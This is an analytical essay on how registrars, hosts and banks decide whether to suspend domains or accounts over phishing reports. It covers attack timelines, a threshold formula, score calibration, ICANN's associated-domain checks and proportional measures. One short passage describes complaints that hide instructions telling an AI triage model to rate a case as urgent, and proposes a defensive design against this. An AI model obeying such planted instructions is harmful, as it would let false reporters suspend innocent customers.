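*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed timeline of phishing attacks. Many phishing pages load logos and other files from the real company's servers, so the company's logs record the visits. The study used a year of these logs from a large financial company, ending in September 2019, to follow attacks from the first visitor to the last. The average attack lasted 21 hours. Security companies detected it nearly nine hours after the first victim arrived, and by then it had lured 62.73% of its victims.

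A registrar that suspended the name at the moment of detection would therefore have saved a little over a third of the victims. Browser warnings shrink that share further. Oest and colleagues estimated that an attack was 72% as effective one hour after detection as it had been before, 44% after two hours, and less than 10% from the seventh hour on. An operator that puts V at $2,000 for a fresh report should use a much lower figure for one that has been in the queue overnight.

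In the same data, fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the victim visited the phishing page, although the quickest came within an hour. A bank that can tell which of its customers visited the page therefore often has time to protect their accounts, even if the registrar acted too late to prevent the password theft.

These figures are from 2018 and 2019 and concern one brand. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out that most phishing pages do not load files from the company they imitate, so the earlier sample may be unusual. They tracked 286,237 reported phishing addresses that imitated more than 1,600 brands, using software to revisit each one every 30 minutes. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of entering the dataset, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. Half of the pages imitating the US Postal Service were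 gone within 1.76 hours. The study did not count victims, so it does not show when the harm occurred.

An experiment with registrars found even shorter lives. For *INFERMAL* (2025), the full paper on the study of malicious registrations that ICANN had summarised, researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains they had not reported. The reports made no visible difference, perhaps because the registrars already subscribed to the same warning feeds. The typical delay still varied by company, from a few minutes at three registrars to nearly four and a half hours at another.

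*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a much longer delay. On average, phishing domains were deregistered 11.5 days after detection, and names that imitate other names took 23 days. But deregistration removes a name from the registry, and a name can stop working long before that, so these averages are a poor guide to how long victims are at risk.

The recent studies agree that most phishing sites are gone within hours. A review team that needs a day to reach a report will mostly look at pages that are already offline, which is the best argument for letting software act first. The argument is weaker for the attacks that do the most damage. In data from Oest and colleagues, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the victims, and the biggest campaign ran for 259 days on one hacked domain, long enough for a person to review it.

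### Where the formula goes wrong

Some results of the formula are hard to defend. At a threshold of 17%, the system may suspend a customer who is five times as likely to be innocent as guilty. For every six such customers it suspends, it stops one phisher and saves strangers $2,000, while five innocent customers lose $400 each. These amounts are equal, which is why 17% is the break-even point. But the people who gain are potential victims who never learn of the suspension, while the customers who lose money did nothing wrong and had no say in the policy. Savings for strangers do not compensate those customers, and most would find little comfort in hearing that the policy works on average.

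The formula also counts only money. A personal site that earns nothing has a W close to zero, so almost any suspicion would be enough to suspend it, while the shop with $5,000 an hour at stake gets a threshold of 91%. The Indian youth organisations whose websites disappeared during a campaign in 2020 would have had very little protection, because the harm to them was a lost chance to be heard. An operator can try to put a price on speech or on a lost e-mail address, but it would be choosing the price to get the threshold it wanted.

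V is also a guess, and a single average hides large differences between attacks. Suppose the average phishing attack does $2,000 of preventable harm, and that harm is as concentrated as the victims were in the 2018–19 data. The largest tenth of attacks would then do about $17,800 each and the rest about $240 each. The threshold for the small site restored in 4 hours would be 2% if the attack is one of the large ones and 62% if it is not. The operator rarely knows which it is when the report arrives.

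Other frauds cost victims more. According to Interisle, Americans who reported losses to investment scam sites linked to FUNNULL, a criminal hosting network, lost more than $150,000 each on average. If acting at once saved one such victim, the threshold for the shop would fall from 91% to 12%. A complainant who wants a fast suspension therefore has a reason to describe the harm in the most alarming terms, and an operator that takes V from the complaint lets the complainant set the standard of proof.

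The formula also doesn't account for compromised domains, which belong to honest customers but have fallen under a criminal's control. The model correctly classifies such a name as abusive, but suspending it still harms someone who broke no rule, so V and W both apply. Interisle classed about 98% of the blocklisted names created in 2025 as malicious registrations, which suggests that the problem is rare among new names, though the figure is partly a result of counting any name blocklisted within 90 days of registration as malicious. But seven of the fifteen biggest campaigns that Oest and colleagues listed ran on compromised domains. A designer should estimate both the probability that the name is in use for abuse and the probability that its holder is responsible, and should require a high value of the second before suspending the whole name.

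### The case for a fixed minimum, and for the victims of delay

One fix is to set a fixed minimum of evidence below which the system may never suspend a whole domain or account on its own, however large V appears to be. The natural candidate is "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts. This minimum would protect the hobby site as well as the shop, and exaggerated claims of harm could not lower it. It also fits the ICANN contract. A registrar that puts the probability of abuse at 17% can hardly claim to have reasonably concluded that the name is being used for abuse, so the contract does not require it to act. In Europe, a suspension at 17% would also be hard to reconcile with the Article 14 duty to be diligent and proportionate.

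The objection to a minimum probability of abuse is that delay also harms people. Take 100 small sites, each with a 40% probability of abuse and a restoration time of 4 hours. Suspending them all would prevent $80,000 of harm and cost innocent customers $24,000. A 50% minimum forbids this, so people who fall for the phishing pages lose their savings to keep the registrar's customers online. These victims are as innocent as the wrongly suspended customers, and they no more agreed to the minimum than the customers would have agreed to suspension without one. On this view, a minimum decides which innocent people bear the risk, and discomfort at suspending someone who is probably innocent is not enough to justify it.

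There is substantial evidence that slow or missing enforcement causes harm. For several domain endings, Interisle checked how many blocklisted names were no longer in the zone, the published list a name must be on to work. It also searched for associated names, which no blocklist had caught but which the same criminals had probably registered in the same batches.

| Ending | Blocklisted names | Of these, gone from the zone | Associated names found | Of these, gone from the zone |
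|---|---|---|---|---|
| .loan | 76,892 | 5,541 (7.2%) | 31,774 | 0 |
| .pink | 19,419 | 3,156 (16.3%) | 8,795 | 0 |
| .gift | 528 | 49 (9%) | 332 | 0 |

These case studies do not give a rate for the whole market. Interisle chose .loan and .pink because they were growing suspiciously fast, but it picked .gift at random from small domain endings with no history of abuse. It also counts a name as blocklisted even if the list's publisher later removed it, and the sponsors of the research include two companies that publish blocklists. Still, much of the evidence was obvious. Tens of thousands of the .loan names were plain numbers in long sequences, and the FBI had publicly attributed 4,418 of them to FUNNULL. The network kept registering names, some through American registrars, after the US government sanctioned it in May 2025.

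Broader data give a milder picture. *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?*, from the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), tracked reports of phishing and malware after ICANN's stricter contract took effect. Registries and registrars acted on 11% of the reports within 24 hours in September 2024 and on about 21% by March 2025. The share acted on within seven days rose from 18% to 48%. A later DNSRF publication gives slightly different figures of 20% within a day and 55% within a week. Both show clear improvement, but the federation says it is too early to credit the contract. It also treats anything slower than 24 hours as a breach, although the abuse clause requires only prompt action.

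DNSRF counted only steps by registries and registrars that stopped the name from working, so a phishing page that the host deleted would still count as a failure. That may explain part of the gap between its eight-day average and the lifetimes of hours that other researchers measured. The NetBeacon Institute's *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026), slides from an abuse-reporting service that the .org registry runs, also notes that an outsider often cannot tell who deleted a domain. An error page may mean that the host closed the account, or only that it blocks visitors from the researcher's country.

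Even with these reservations, the figures do not justify a lower threshold. When a name is on several blocklists and in a numbered series that the FBI has published, the evidence against it is far above any minimum a designer would consider. The operators left such names running because they did not look, did not care or made money from the sales, so letting them suspend at 17% would not have made them act sooner. Acting more often on strong evidence would help the victims of delay without putting more innocent customers at risk.

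For the cases in between, the cost of a minimum depends on how quickly someone can review the case. Suppose the $2,000 of preventable harm is spread evenly over the 12 hours that an average attack continued after detection. A one-hour check then allows only about $167 in additional harm, so suspending the small site immediately is better than waiting for the check only if the system is more than 71% sure, not 17%. If victims arrive faster at first and a quarter of the harm falls in that hour, the threshold is 44%. When a check is available within the hour, the formula and the minimum are therefore fairly close. Without one, an operator must choose between suspending customers who are probably innocent and leaving probable victims exposed. The minimum is still the better default for a whole domain or account, because the operator can hire more reviewers and the suspended customer cannot.

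### Turning a score into a probability

The threshold formula requires p to be an accurate probability of abuse. Most detection models produce a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.95 means a 95% probability of abuse only if the model is calibrated, so that about 95% of the names scoring near 0.95 really are abusive. A model can rank every abusive name above every innocent one and still be badly calibrated. The operator can use such a model's ranking to decide which names to examine first, but can't use its scores as p in the formula.

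Training is a common source of the error. Because abuse is rare, developers often train a model on equal numbers of abusive and innocent names to give it enough examples of both. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 if half of all names are abusive. At the invented registrar, the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the true odds are 19 to 999 and the probability of abuse is 1.9%. A registrar that put 95% into the formula would suspend the shop with a 4-hour restoration time, because 95% exceeds that shop's 91% threshold, even though the shop was almost certainly innocent. At a company where most new names are abusive, the raw score may be too low, and the same correction would raise it.

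After correcting for the base rate, the operator also needs to check the scores against its own cases. It should take a random sample from each range of scores, have reviewers establish which names were truly abusive, and compare the share of abusive names with the score. If only 60% of the names that scored around 0.9 were abusive, the system should treat 0.9 as 60%. Standard statistical methods can fit a smooth curve through these comparisons to give every score a corrected probability. The reviewers should not see the scores or rely on the blocklists the model uses, because otherwise the test would only confirm that the model agrees with its own sources. A model that explains its decisions in words and states its confidence needs the same test, since a stated 90% may not mean a 90% chance of abuse.

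The sample has to be larger than many operators would expect. If people check 50 names in a score range and find that 40 (80%) are abusive, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That range is too wide to show whether a case passes a threshold of 78%. With 1,000 names, the uncertainty falls to about 2.5 points either way. Small operators may never collect that many, and they would do better to set a cautious cut-off and send more cases to a person than to trust a probability that only looks precise.

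A model can also be calibrated on average and still give nearly every name the wrong probability. At the invented registrar, 49% of flagged names are abusive, so a system that assigned 49% to every flag would pass an overall test, even though the correct figure is 95% for the newest names and 9% for older ones. The operator should therefore run the comparison separately for groups with different base rates, including at least new and old names. It should also test groups the model may misclassify, such as sites in languages that were scarce in its training data.

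A system's calibration gets worse as its customers change. The .loan domain had only 7,000 names in January 2024. By September 2025 it had 132,258, and Interisle estimated that criminals had registered more than 82% of them. A probability of abuse that was right for .loan at the start of 2024 would have been far too low a year later. Once the criminals let their names expire, a probability adjusted to the surge would become too high, and the system would be more likely to wrongly suspend the remaining customers.

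## Checking the evidence behind a report

An operator can use a calibrated score to estimate how often similar cases turn out to be abusive, but the abuse desk, the team that handles reports, still has to find out what happened in this one. It should establish that the abuse exists, that it is on the domain name or page in the report, that the holder is responsible and not the victim of a hacker, and that the reporter is credible.

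A report can be wrong about whether a page is phishing, whether it is on the reported name, or whether the holder put it there, and still be right about the rest. By Corcoran's account, the report about itch.io pointed to a real page but gave it the wrong label. In other cases the label is right but the holder is innocent. Suppose a reviewer at the invented registrar is 95% sure that a page is phishing, 97% sure that it is on the reported name and, if both are true, 80% sure that the holder put it there. The chance that a suspension would stop a real attack is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92%. The chance that it would also fall on the person to blame is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.80, or 74%. A reviewer who records only one confidence figure will probably record the 92%.

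### ICANN's standard beside those for trademark disputes

ICANN explained what it means by actionable evidence in a 2024 advisory. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) restates the definition. It comes from the Generic Names Supporting Organization, which makes ICANN's policy for generic domain endings. A registrar must base its reasonable conclusion that someone is using a name for DNS abuse on information "readily available" to it, from its own analysis or an outside report. If the abuse comes and goes, the reporter should supply evidence of the pattern, which in practice means several dated observations.

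The standard concerns how the name is used, not who is using it, so a hacked shop that unknowingly hosts a phishing page can meet it. The contract then requires action, but not necessarily suspending the shop.

Trademark disputes over domain names have more definite standards. Under the ordinary procedure, the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy, the complainant must show that the name is confusingly similar to a trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The panel decides on the balance of probabilities. ICANN also has a faster and cheaper procedure for obvious cases, the Uniform Rapid Suspension system, which applies mainly to domain endings introduced since 2013. It requires "clear and convincing evidence". Courts don't attach a percentage to this phrase, but commentators often put it at around 75%.

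| Procedure | Standard of proof | Holder's time to answer first | Result if the complaint succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain dispute | More likely than not | 20 days | Transfer or cancellation of the name |
| Uniform Rapid Suspension | Clear and convincing evidence | 14 days | Suspension for the rest of the registration period |
| Report of DNS abuse to a registrar | Reasonable determination from readily available information | None required | Prompt action to stop or disrupt the abuse |

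The rapid system demands stronger proof than the ordinary procedure, even though it only suspends a name and the ordinary procedure can permanently transfer it to someone else. This is probably because a quick decision based on little evidence is easier to get wrong. By that logic, a registrar that suspends a name within an hour, without hearing from the holder, should need the strongest proof of all.

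The argument is weaker for phishing, because victims lose money during a two-week wait that most trademark disputes can tolerate. Phishing is also easier to prove. Anyone who opens the page can see that it imitates a bank and asks for a password, whereas bad faith is a conclusion about the holder's intentions. "More likely than not" can therefore remain the minimum standard for finding that the abuse exists. Deciding that the holder is responsible means judging intentions, as in a trademark case, so "clear and convincing" is a better standard for that finding.

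### Looking at the right page

The desk should first open the reported address on an isolated machine. Many phishing pages appear only to visitors from one country, to phones, or to people who follow the exact link from the message, so a blank page does not prove the report false. If the page is blank, the reviewer should try again from the reporter's country and on the same kind of device.

To check a phishing report, the reviewer needs to see whom the page imitates, what it asks visitors for and where its form sends their answers. A report containing only the word "phishing" is an allegation without evidence. The DSA requires hosts to make it easy for a reporter to give a reasoned explanation, the exact location of the material, a name and e-mail address, and a statement of good faith. A registrar could ask for the same details, plus a screenshot and the time and time zone of the observation.

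A report of real abuse sometimes identifies the wrong domain, site or IP address. Anyone can forge the sender's address in an e-mail, so spam that appears to come from a shop's domain may have nothing to do with the shop. The links in the message, and the headers that record which servers handled it, are better evidence. But a link can also go through a redirect on a harmless site to a phishing page elsewhere. IP addresses can pass to a new customer within hours, so a host may blame the wrong customer if the report doesn't give an exact time.

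### Telling a hacked customer from a criminal

GNSO's definition of a compromised domain includes both honest customers' names that a criminal has taken over and otherwise harmless names that are used for abuse without the holder's consent. A marketplace where one user uploads a phishing page seems to qualify, so itch.io could have counted as compromised even if the Funko page had been real phishing.

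Some signs of whether a criminal registered a domain or hacked an existing site are easy to spot. A criminal's domain name often imitates the target, is a few days old, has no other content and belongs to a batch of similar names. A hacked site has usually been running for years, and the abusive page sits in an obscure folder while the rest of the site works normally. Criminals also buy old, expired names to avoid looking new, so the desk should check whether the name recently changed hands.

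A domain name's age also affects how likely its holder is to be responsible for the abuse. Suppose that 2% of the invented registrar's 1,800 abusive new names are compromised, in line with Interisle's figure, and that half of its 200 abusive older names are. Software that treats confirmed phishing as proof of the holder's guilt would then be right about 98% of the new names but only 50% of the older ones.

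A criminal can claim to have been hacked. An honest holder can usually remove the page, change the passwords and explain what happened, and these steps are better evidence than the claim alone. If phishing returns to the same domain a few days later, that counts against the holder, although a hasty repair can leave the original vulnerability open.

### Guilt by association

Interisle's work on .loan showed that criminals who lose one domain name go on using the others they bought with it. A proposal to make registrars look for those other names was at an early stage before the Seville meeting and became a full draft on 18 August 2026. Under the draft, a registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse on one name would have to carry out an associated domain check, which means finding the names linked to it and investigating whether someone is using them for abuse too.

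Neither an unsubstantiated report nor a prediction of future abuse triggers the check, but past abuse can, even if the reported name is no longer active. This is sensible because a phishing page that has disappeared is no reason to suspend its own name but may still help the registrar find many other abusive names. The check must begin "promptly", but there is no fixed deadline. The registrar only has to check names in its own portfolio, using information it can reasonably access in its normal operations.

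The draft lists indicators of association without ranking them. They include a shared account or registered holder, common naming patterns, shared nameservers (the machines that answer address queries for a domain) and the characteristics of a known campaign. No single indicator is conclusive in every case. ISPCP, the ICANN constituency for internet and connectivity providers, ranked such indicators by reliability in its *Early Community Input* to the working group. The table gives its ranking, along with innocent explanations that a reviewer should rule out.

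| Signal linking two names | ISPCP's ranking | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same verified customer account or payment details | High | A web agency holds names for many clients, or a thief has broken into the account |
| Names registered in rapid sequence from the same session | High, particularly with known abuse patterns | An investor or brand owner bought in bulk |
| Identical nameservers, combined with signs of abuse | High | The registrar gives the same nameservers to all its customers |
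| Same registrant e-mail address | Medium | Someone reused or faked the address |
| Overlapping postal address or telephone number | Medium | The names share a reseller or a privacy service |
| Similar names in different accounts | Low | Both holders chose ordinary words |
| Similar history of abuse reports | Low | The same careless reporter complained about both |
| Same hosting provider or numerical address only | Not sufficient | Unrelated customers share one machine |

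Compromised names do not trigger the check, but this does not protect every hacked customer. *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*, notes on the March 2026 meeting by CENTR, the association of European country-code registries, asks whether a registrant could lose all their domains after a hack. This could happen if a thief logs in to a customer's account with a stolen password and buys phishing names with the saved card. Those names are malicious registrations and do trigger the check. The customer's legitimate names are in the same account, and a shared account is the strongest link in the ranking. A reviewer should look for a recent login from a new place or a sudden change in buying habits before treating the account as one person's work.

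The draft also warns registrars not to assume that one malicious actor controls all the names that share a reseller, a privacy service or some contact data, since those names may have different owners. But this warning is implementation guidance, which a registrar may depart from for a valid reason. It was also one of only two items on which the group did not reach full consensus, after ICANN's advisory committee for ordinary internet users objected.

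How much a link proves depends on the base rate, as with any other flag. Suppose a particular kind of link to a confirmed phishing name is 200 times as common among abusive names as among innocent ones. For the invented registrar's newest names, the starting odds of abuse are 1,800 to 98,200, and the link raises the probability to 79%. For its older names, the starting odds are 200 to 1,899,800, and the link raises the probability to only 2%. So when a check leads from a week-old phishing name to a ten-year-old shop in the same account, the link is very weak evidence against the shop.

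To measure how common such links are, ICANN researchers took domain names that security feeds had reported in September 2025 and looked for related ones using public data such as registration times, nameservers and IP addresses. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reported in October 2026 that 56.4% of the malicious names had at least one associated domain. This supports looking for related names, but the figure does not show what share of them were malicious, which a registrar needs to know before suspending one. The researchers also estimated that the method could have caught only 4.6% of the sample earlier, given current limits on data processing. A registrar's own checks might do better, because it can see payment details and login records that the researchers could not.

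### The 73 domains

On 2 July 2026, Farzaneh Badii, a member of the working group, described a case to its mailing list that shows how such a check could go wrong. A reply by another member, the lawyer Marc Trachtenberg, preserves her message (Trachtenberg (2026), in *when ADC leads to bulk suspension and sweeps in innocent registrants*). By her account, a registrar disabled 73 domains with a single form notice and locked the customer's whole account. The registrar wrote that the names "appear to have been recently registered for the purpose of abuse". It cited one internal reference number but did not specify the type of abuse or give evidence about any individual name. At least four of the 73 had reportedly never belonged to the customer.

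This is one participant's account. Badii did not name the registrar on the list, though she offered to on request, and nobody from the company has given its side. Trachtenberg asked to see the notice and the list of domains, and disputed her view that registrars lose almost nothing by suspending too much. The message also describes a large share of the names as short or dictionary-style words of the kind investors buy to resell. That is a fair reason not to treat the purchases as suspicious in themselves, but it does not show that the names were harmless.

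If accurate, the four stray domains are the most telling detail. A registrar has records of which account holds each of its names, and software can check 73 names against those records in under a second. A mismatch suggests that the list came from pattern matching or an outside feed and that nobody ran this check before the notice went out. There are other possible explanations, such as a reseller whose customers appeared under one account, but in each case the registrar had reason to stop and recheck the other 69 because the process that produced the list had already made a visible error.

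The notice also seems to have applied a judgment about the account to every name in it. NCSG (2025), which represents non-commercial users at ICANN, had warned of bulk suspensions based on association before the working group existed. Rules written since then would not clearly prevent another case like this one. The draft says investigation should remain distinct from action, but it does not require separate evidence for each name a registrar suspends, and it gives the holder no way to challenge the result.

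### The consultation and the Bali meeting

Many commenters on the draft wanted a firmer line between a link between domains and a finding of abuse. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, published six days before the 28 September deadline, found broad support for the checks and repeated calls for limits on weak evidence. Fatima Cambronero, who commented as an individual, distinguished the evidence that starts a check from the evidence that connects another domain to it and the evidence that justifies acting against that other domain. ISPCP backed the recommendations as a package but said that circumstantial indicators should not be decisive by themselves.

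Cambronero's distinction is the most useful idea in the consultation, and designers can build it into software without waiting for ICANN. The system should store a link between two names as a reason to open a case on the second name. That case should start with no finding of abuse and meet the usual evidence threshold on its own evidence. ISPCP suggested allowing 7 to 14 days to complete a check, which is far too slow for an active phishing page but reasonable for a name that has not yet been used for abuse.

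The working group's chair, Paul McGrady, had hoped in June to draft the final report at the October meeting in Bali or come very close, according to a GNSO (2026) transcript. At that meeting, the governments' advisory committee pressed for the checks to be in force before the next round of new domain endings goes live, the German newsletter Domain Brief reported in *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. The committee's communiqué contained no formal advice to ICANN's board. In November, CENTR's policy director argued for weighing each case individually, with a public authority where necessary, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*. The final report must go through the GNSO Council and the board before the checks bind any registrar.

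The governments also encouraged registrars to share information with each other. This could expose a criminal who registers domain names with several companies, but it could also spread one company's mistake to the others. A registrar that receives a warning from another should treat it as an outside report and look for its own evidence.

### How far to trust a reporter

Operators cannot check every report equally closely, so many keep a faster queue for reporters with a good record. The DSA formalises this for platforms. A national regulator can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms and works accurately, and platforms must then give its notices priority. Those notices can still be wrong, and the regulator can revoke the status if the organisation sends too many poor ones. Registrars are outside this system, so a registrar that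 gives a bank or a security firm a faster queue does so under its own rules.

An operator needs a longer record of correct reports than it may expect before trusting a source. If it has checked 30 reports from one source and found all of them correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. After 300 correct reports, the upper limit falls to about 1%. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of error-free cases. If the source sends 1,000 reports a month, a 10% error rate could mean 100 wrongful suspensions a month, and a 1% rate could mean 10.

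Operators should also limit their trust in a reporter to particular types of claim. A brand-protection contractor may nearly always be right that a page shows its client's logo but be much less reliable when it calls the page phishing. An operator that acts on trusted reports without checking them will never discover the errors, so the reporter's record will look perfect. Staff should check a random sample of trusted reports as carefully as reports from strangers. They also need to confirm that a report comes from the trusted source, because a criminal who can pose as a bank's security team could get sites shut down.

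ISPCP warned the working group that outside reports vary widely in quality and should not start an associated domain check by themselves. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), whose members include companies that suffer from phishing, also wanted abuse confirmed on the first domain name before the check began. Because groups with such different interests agree, confirming abuse before widening the search is probably a good rule for any operator.

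### Several sources that are really one

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a report is 50 times as likely for an abusive name as for an innocent one. For one of the invented registrar's newest names, one report gives a 48% probability of abuse, and two independent reports give 98%. If the second reporter copied the first, the probability stays at 48%, even though the file contains two reports.

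Several blocklist entries for the same site may not be independent evidence. Some publishers import entries from one another, and one complainant can send the same allegation to several of them. An entry may also be out of date, because lists can be slow to remove a site after its owner has cleaned it. In CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, researchers defend blocklist data as reliable. They may well be right about the lists as a whole, but two accurate lists can still share an error about one shop. A reviewer should ask when each list added the name, what reason it gave, and whether its publisher saw the page or took the entry from someone else.

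The score from the operator's own model may not be independent of the complaint. If the model takes a blocklist as an input and the complaint cites the same blocklist, the two count as one piece of evidence. The most valuable corroboration is usually something the operator observed directly, such as a password form on the page. A bank's confirmation that it doesn't own the site is also useful, because a suspected imitation could be the bank's own new campaign page.

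### Reports by AI and reports by rivals

A detailed, well-written complaint used to show that somebody had spent time on it. AI models can now produce thousands of them, with technical language and plausible but invented particulars. Operators should not reject reports for sounding machine-written, because honest victims use the same tools, especially when they write in a second language. It is better to judge a report by what the desk can confirm. Software can quickly test whether the address exists and shows a login form, and whether the quoted registration date is correct. Screenshots are weaker evidence than they once were because AI can fabricate them, so the operator should take its own.

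If an AI model does the triage, a reporter can attack the system by hiding instructions in a complaint that tell the model to rate the case as urgent and certain. The model should treat the complaint's text only as material to assess, and a separate program should collect the evidence and apply the threshold. A persuasive complaint can then move a case to the front of the queue but cannot decide the outcome.

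Some complainants only want to get the target suspended. In its submission, ISPCP worried that abuse enforcement could be used as a cover for attacks on political, journalistic or civil society groups, and a business can attack a competitor the same way. A crude attempt might be fifty similarly worded complaints sent from new e-mail addresses within an hour. A system that counts reports would overstate the evidence, while one that counts independent observations would record one claim at most.

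Planted evidence is harder to detect. An attacker can upload a phishing page to a rival's customer forum, or send spam linking to the rival's site, and then report the site. The abuse is real and involves the reported domain name, so a reviewer who checks nothing else will suspend the victim. Reviewers can ask who was able to put the page there and how long it had been up when the complaint arrived. A page that appeared ten minutes before a polished report deserves suspicion. Neither timing nor rivalry proves bad faith, though, because a competitor may be the first to notice a genuine scam.

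### What to store with each decision

Phishing pages vanish within hours, so anyone who reviews a suspension later will depend on what the operator saved at the time. GNSO's draft would make registrars able to show what triggered a check and when, what information they reviewed, how many associated domains they found and what they did about them. ISPCP would add the criteria for association and the steps of the investigation. A file that lets a stranger judge the decision needs somewhat more, though it should hold no more personal data than that purpose requires:

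- the original report, with its time of arrival, the reporter's identity and any known business interest in the outcome;
- the exact address of the abuse, with the time, time zone, country and device of each observation;
- the operator's own screenshot and saved copy of the page, including where its form sends data;
- the result of a last look immediately before the suspension;
- the account that held the name at that moment, according to the operator's own records;
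- the rule at stake and the facts that support each part of it;
- the signs for and against a hack, such as the name's age, its other content and recent logins;
- the model's version, its raw score, the corrected probability and the threshold in force;
- each outside source, with the date on which it first listed the name and the origin of its entry;
- for every associated name, the link that led to it and the separate evidence that it is abusive;
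- any reply from the holder and the time it arrived;
- the name of the employee who made the decision, or a note that software made it alone.

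## Choosing the smallest measure and limiting its reach

An operator with complete evidence that a page is abusive still has to decide how much to suspend. The hold on itch.io would have been too broad even if the one reported page had been stealing passwords.

### From a warning to deletion

The table lists the main measures, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What else it breaks | How fast the operator can undo it |
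|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Any operator | Abuse that a careless or hacked customer then fixes | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Hold on one payment | Bank, payment firm, marketplace | Onward transfer of the disputed money | The customer's use of that sum | Minutes |
| Removal of one page or listing | Platform, host that manages the files | Visits to that item | Links to the item | Minutes, if the operator kept a copy |
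| Read-only account | Platform, host | New posts, uploads and listings | The customer's trade and replies to buyers | Minutes |
| Temporary hold on a whole domain or account | Registrar, host, platform, bank | Everything the customer does there | E-mail, subdomains, wages, anyone who depends on the customer | Minutes to lift, but up to a day to reach every visitor |
| Full suspension with no end date | Registrar, host, platform, bank | The same activity, and the customer's return | All of the above, and in time the regular buyers | Access returns in minutes, lost business may not return |
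| Deletion | Registrar, host, platform | Any later use | The data, the evidence and sometimes the name itself | Often never |

Registrars have the fewest options, but besides suspending a name they can warn the customer, pass the complaint to the host, lock the name against transfer to another registrar, or stop the account from buying more names. Blocking new purchases does little harm to an honest customer and prevents a phisher from replacing lost names. A host can block outgoing e-mail from a hacked server without taking the website down. A content delivery network can show visitors a warning before they reach a suspicious page.

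A bank can limit a restriction by the direction of transfers as well as by amount. Blocking transfers out of an account preserves stolen money for its rightful owner, and blocking transfers in protects the next victim. If a shop has received one suspicious payment, the bank doesn't need to apply either block to the rest of the shop's money.

A read-only account is useful when the customer may have been hacked, because the attacker can't add anything new. But the customer must still be able to log in and delete any phishing page the attacker put up, or the restriction prolongs the abuse. If a criminal deletes the page to hide the evidence, the operator still has the copy it saved. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has called for penalties between a warning and a ban.

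An operator should never delete a customer's files before the time for an appeal has run out and any pending appeal is over. For platforms covered by the DSA, that means waiting at least six months. A customer who wins an appeal after the files are deleted gets back an empty account. The operator also loses the material it would need to defend its decision, and the police may lose evidence against a real criminal. Some material is illegal to display and may be illegal to keep, so the operator must follow the preservation rules for that category. It can move everything else to storage that only reviewers can open and schedule its deletion for after the appeal period.

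Data can also disappear without anyone deciding to delete it. A domain name on hold may expire before the appeal ends, and a stranger may then buy it. If a bank freezes a customer's card and the customer's hosting payments stop, the host may automatically erase the customer's files. A registrar or host that suspends a customer should therefore keep accepting renewals and pause automatic deletions for that account.

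### Comparing each measure with the next one down

The break-even formula compared a suspension with doing nothing, but an operator can usually take a milder measure. The benefit of the suspension is then only the additional harm it prevents. Suppose the host can delete a phishing page on a small hacked site within an hour. At the rate of harm assumed earlier, holding the domain immediately would prevent only about $167 more in harm than waiting for the host. A four-hour hold would cost the site $400, so deleting the page is the better choice even if the phishing is certain.

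Wide measures also harm third parties, and this harm occurs whether or not the accused customer is guilty. Let C be the harm to everyone else who depends on the service. Acting is worthwhile if

p × V > (1 − p) × W + C, which rearranges to p > (W + C) / (V + W).

If C is at least as large as V, the required probability reaches 100% or more, and no evidence can justify the measure. For example, a four-hour hold on a marketplace with 200 sellers who each lose $20 an hour costs those sellers $16,000 in total. If the hold prevents $2,000 of harm and costs the marketplace itself $400, the formula gives a threshold of 683%, so the registrar should send the complaint to the marketplace or its host instead. If the hold would save one victim from losing $150,000, the threshold falls to 11%, and the fixed minimum of "more likely than not" would apply.

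### The Thai account freezes of September 2025

In 2025, Thai banks learned how much the size of a hold matters. Criminals there move stolen money through mule accounts, which they open with someone else's identity or borrow or buy from the owners. The central bank's governor said the money was gone in about three minutes, while victims took more than 18 hours to notice, according to The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025). By then the first mule account is usually empty, so recovering the money requires tracing it beyond that account.

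The Anti-Online Scam Operation Centre, which runs a government hotline, and the commercial banks therefore widened their tracing and began to freeze accounts that had received money from mule accounts, as the central bank's assistant governor Daranee Saeju explained in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). But the gangs, which had previously turned stolen money into cryptocurrency, were now also buying goods with it and reselling them. They started with large retailers and moved on to small vendors, the head of the cyber police told reporters in The Nation's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* (2025). A shopkeeper who sold a fan to a scammer had thus received money from a mule account.

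Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Thai Newsroom's *merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) relayed cases that a Facebook page had collected from the people affected, which are unverified. One person's account was frozen twice over a transfer of 860 baht (about $26), because the police sent a second order to the bank's head office after the branch had lifted the first. A merchant needed almost two months and 20 kilograms of documents to get an account released. The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025) reported a more formal complaint from a hospital doctor, who lost the use of nine accounts, including those that received his salary, after a gang opened an electronic wallet with his identity number.

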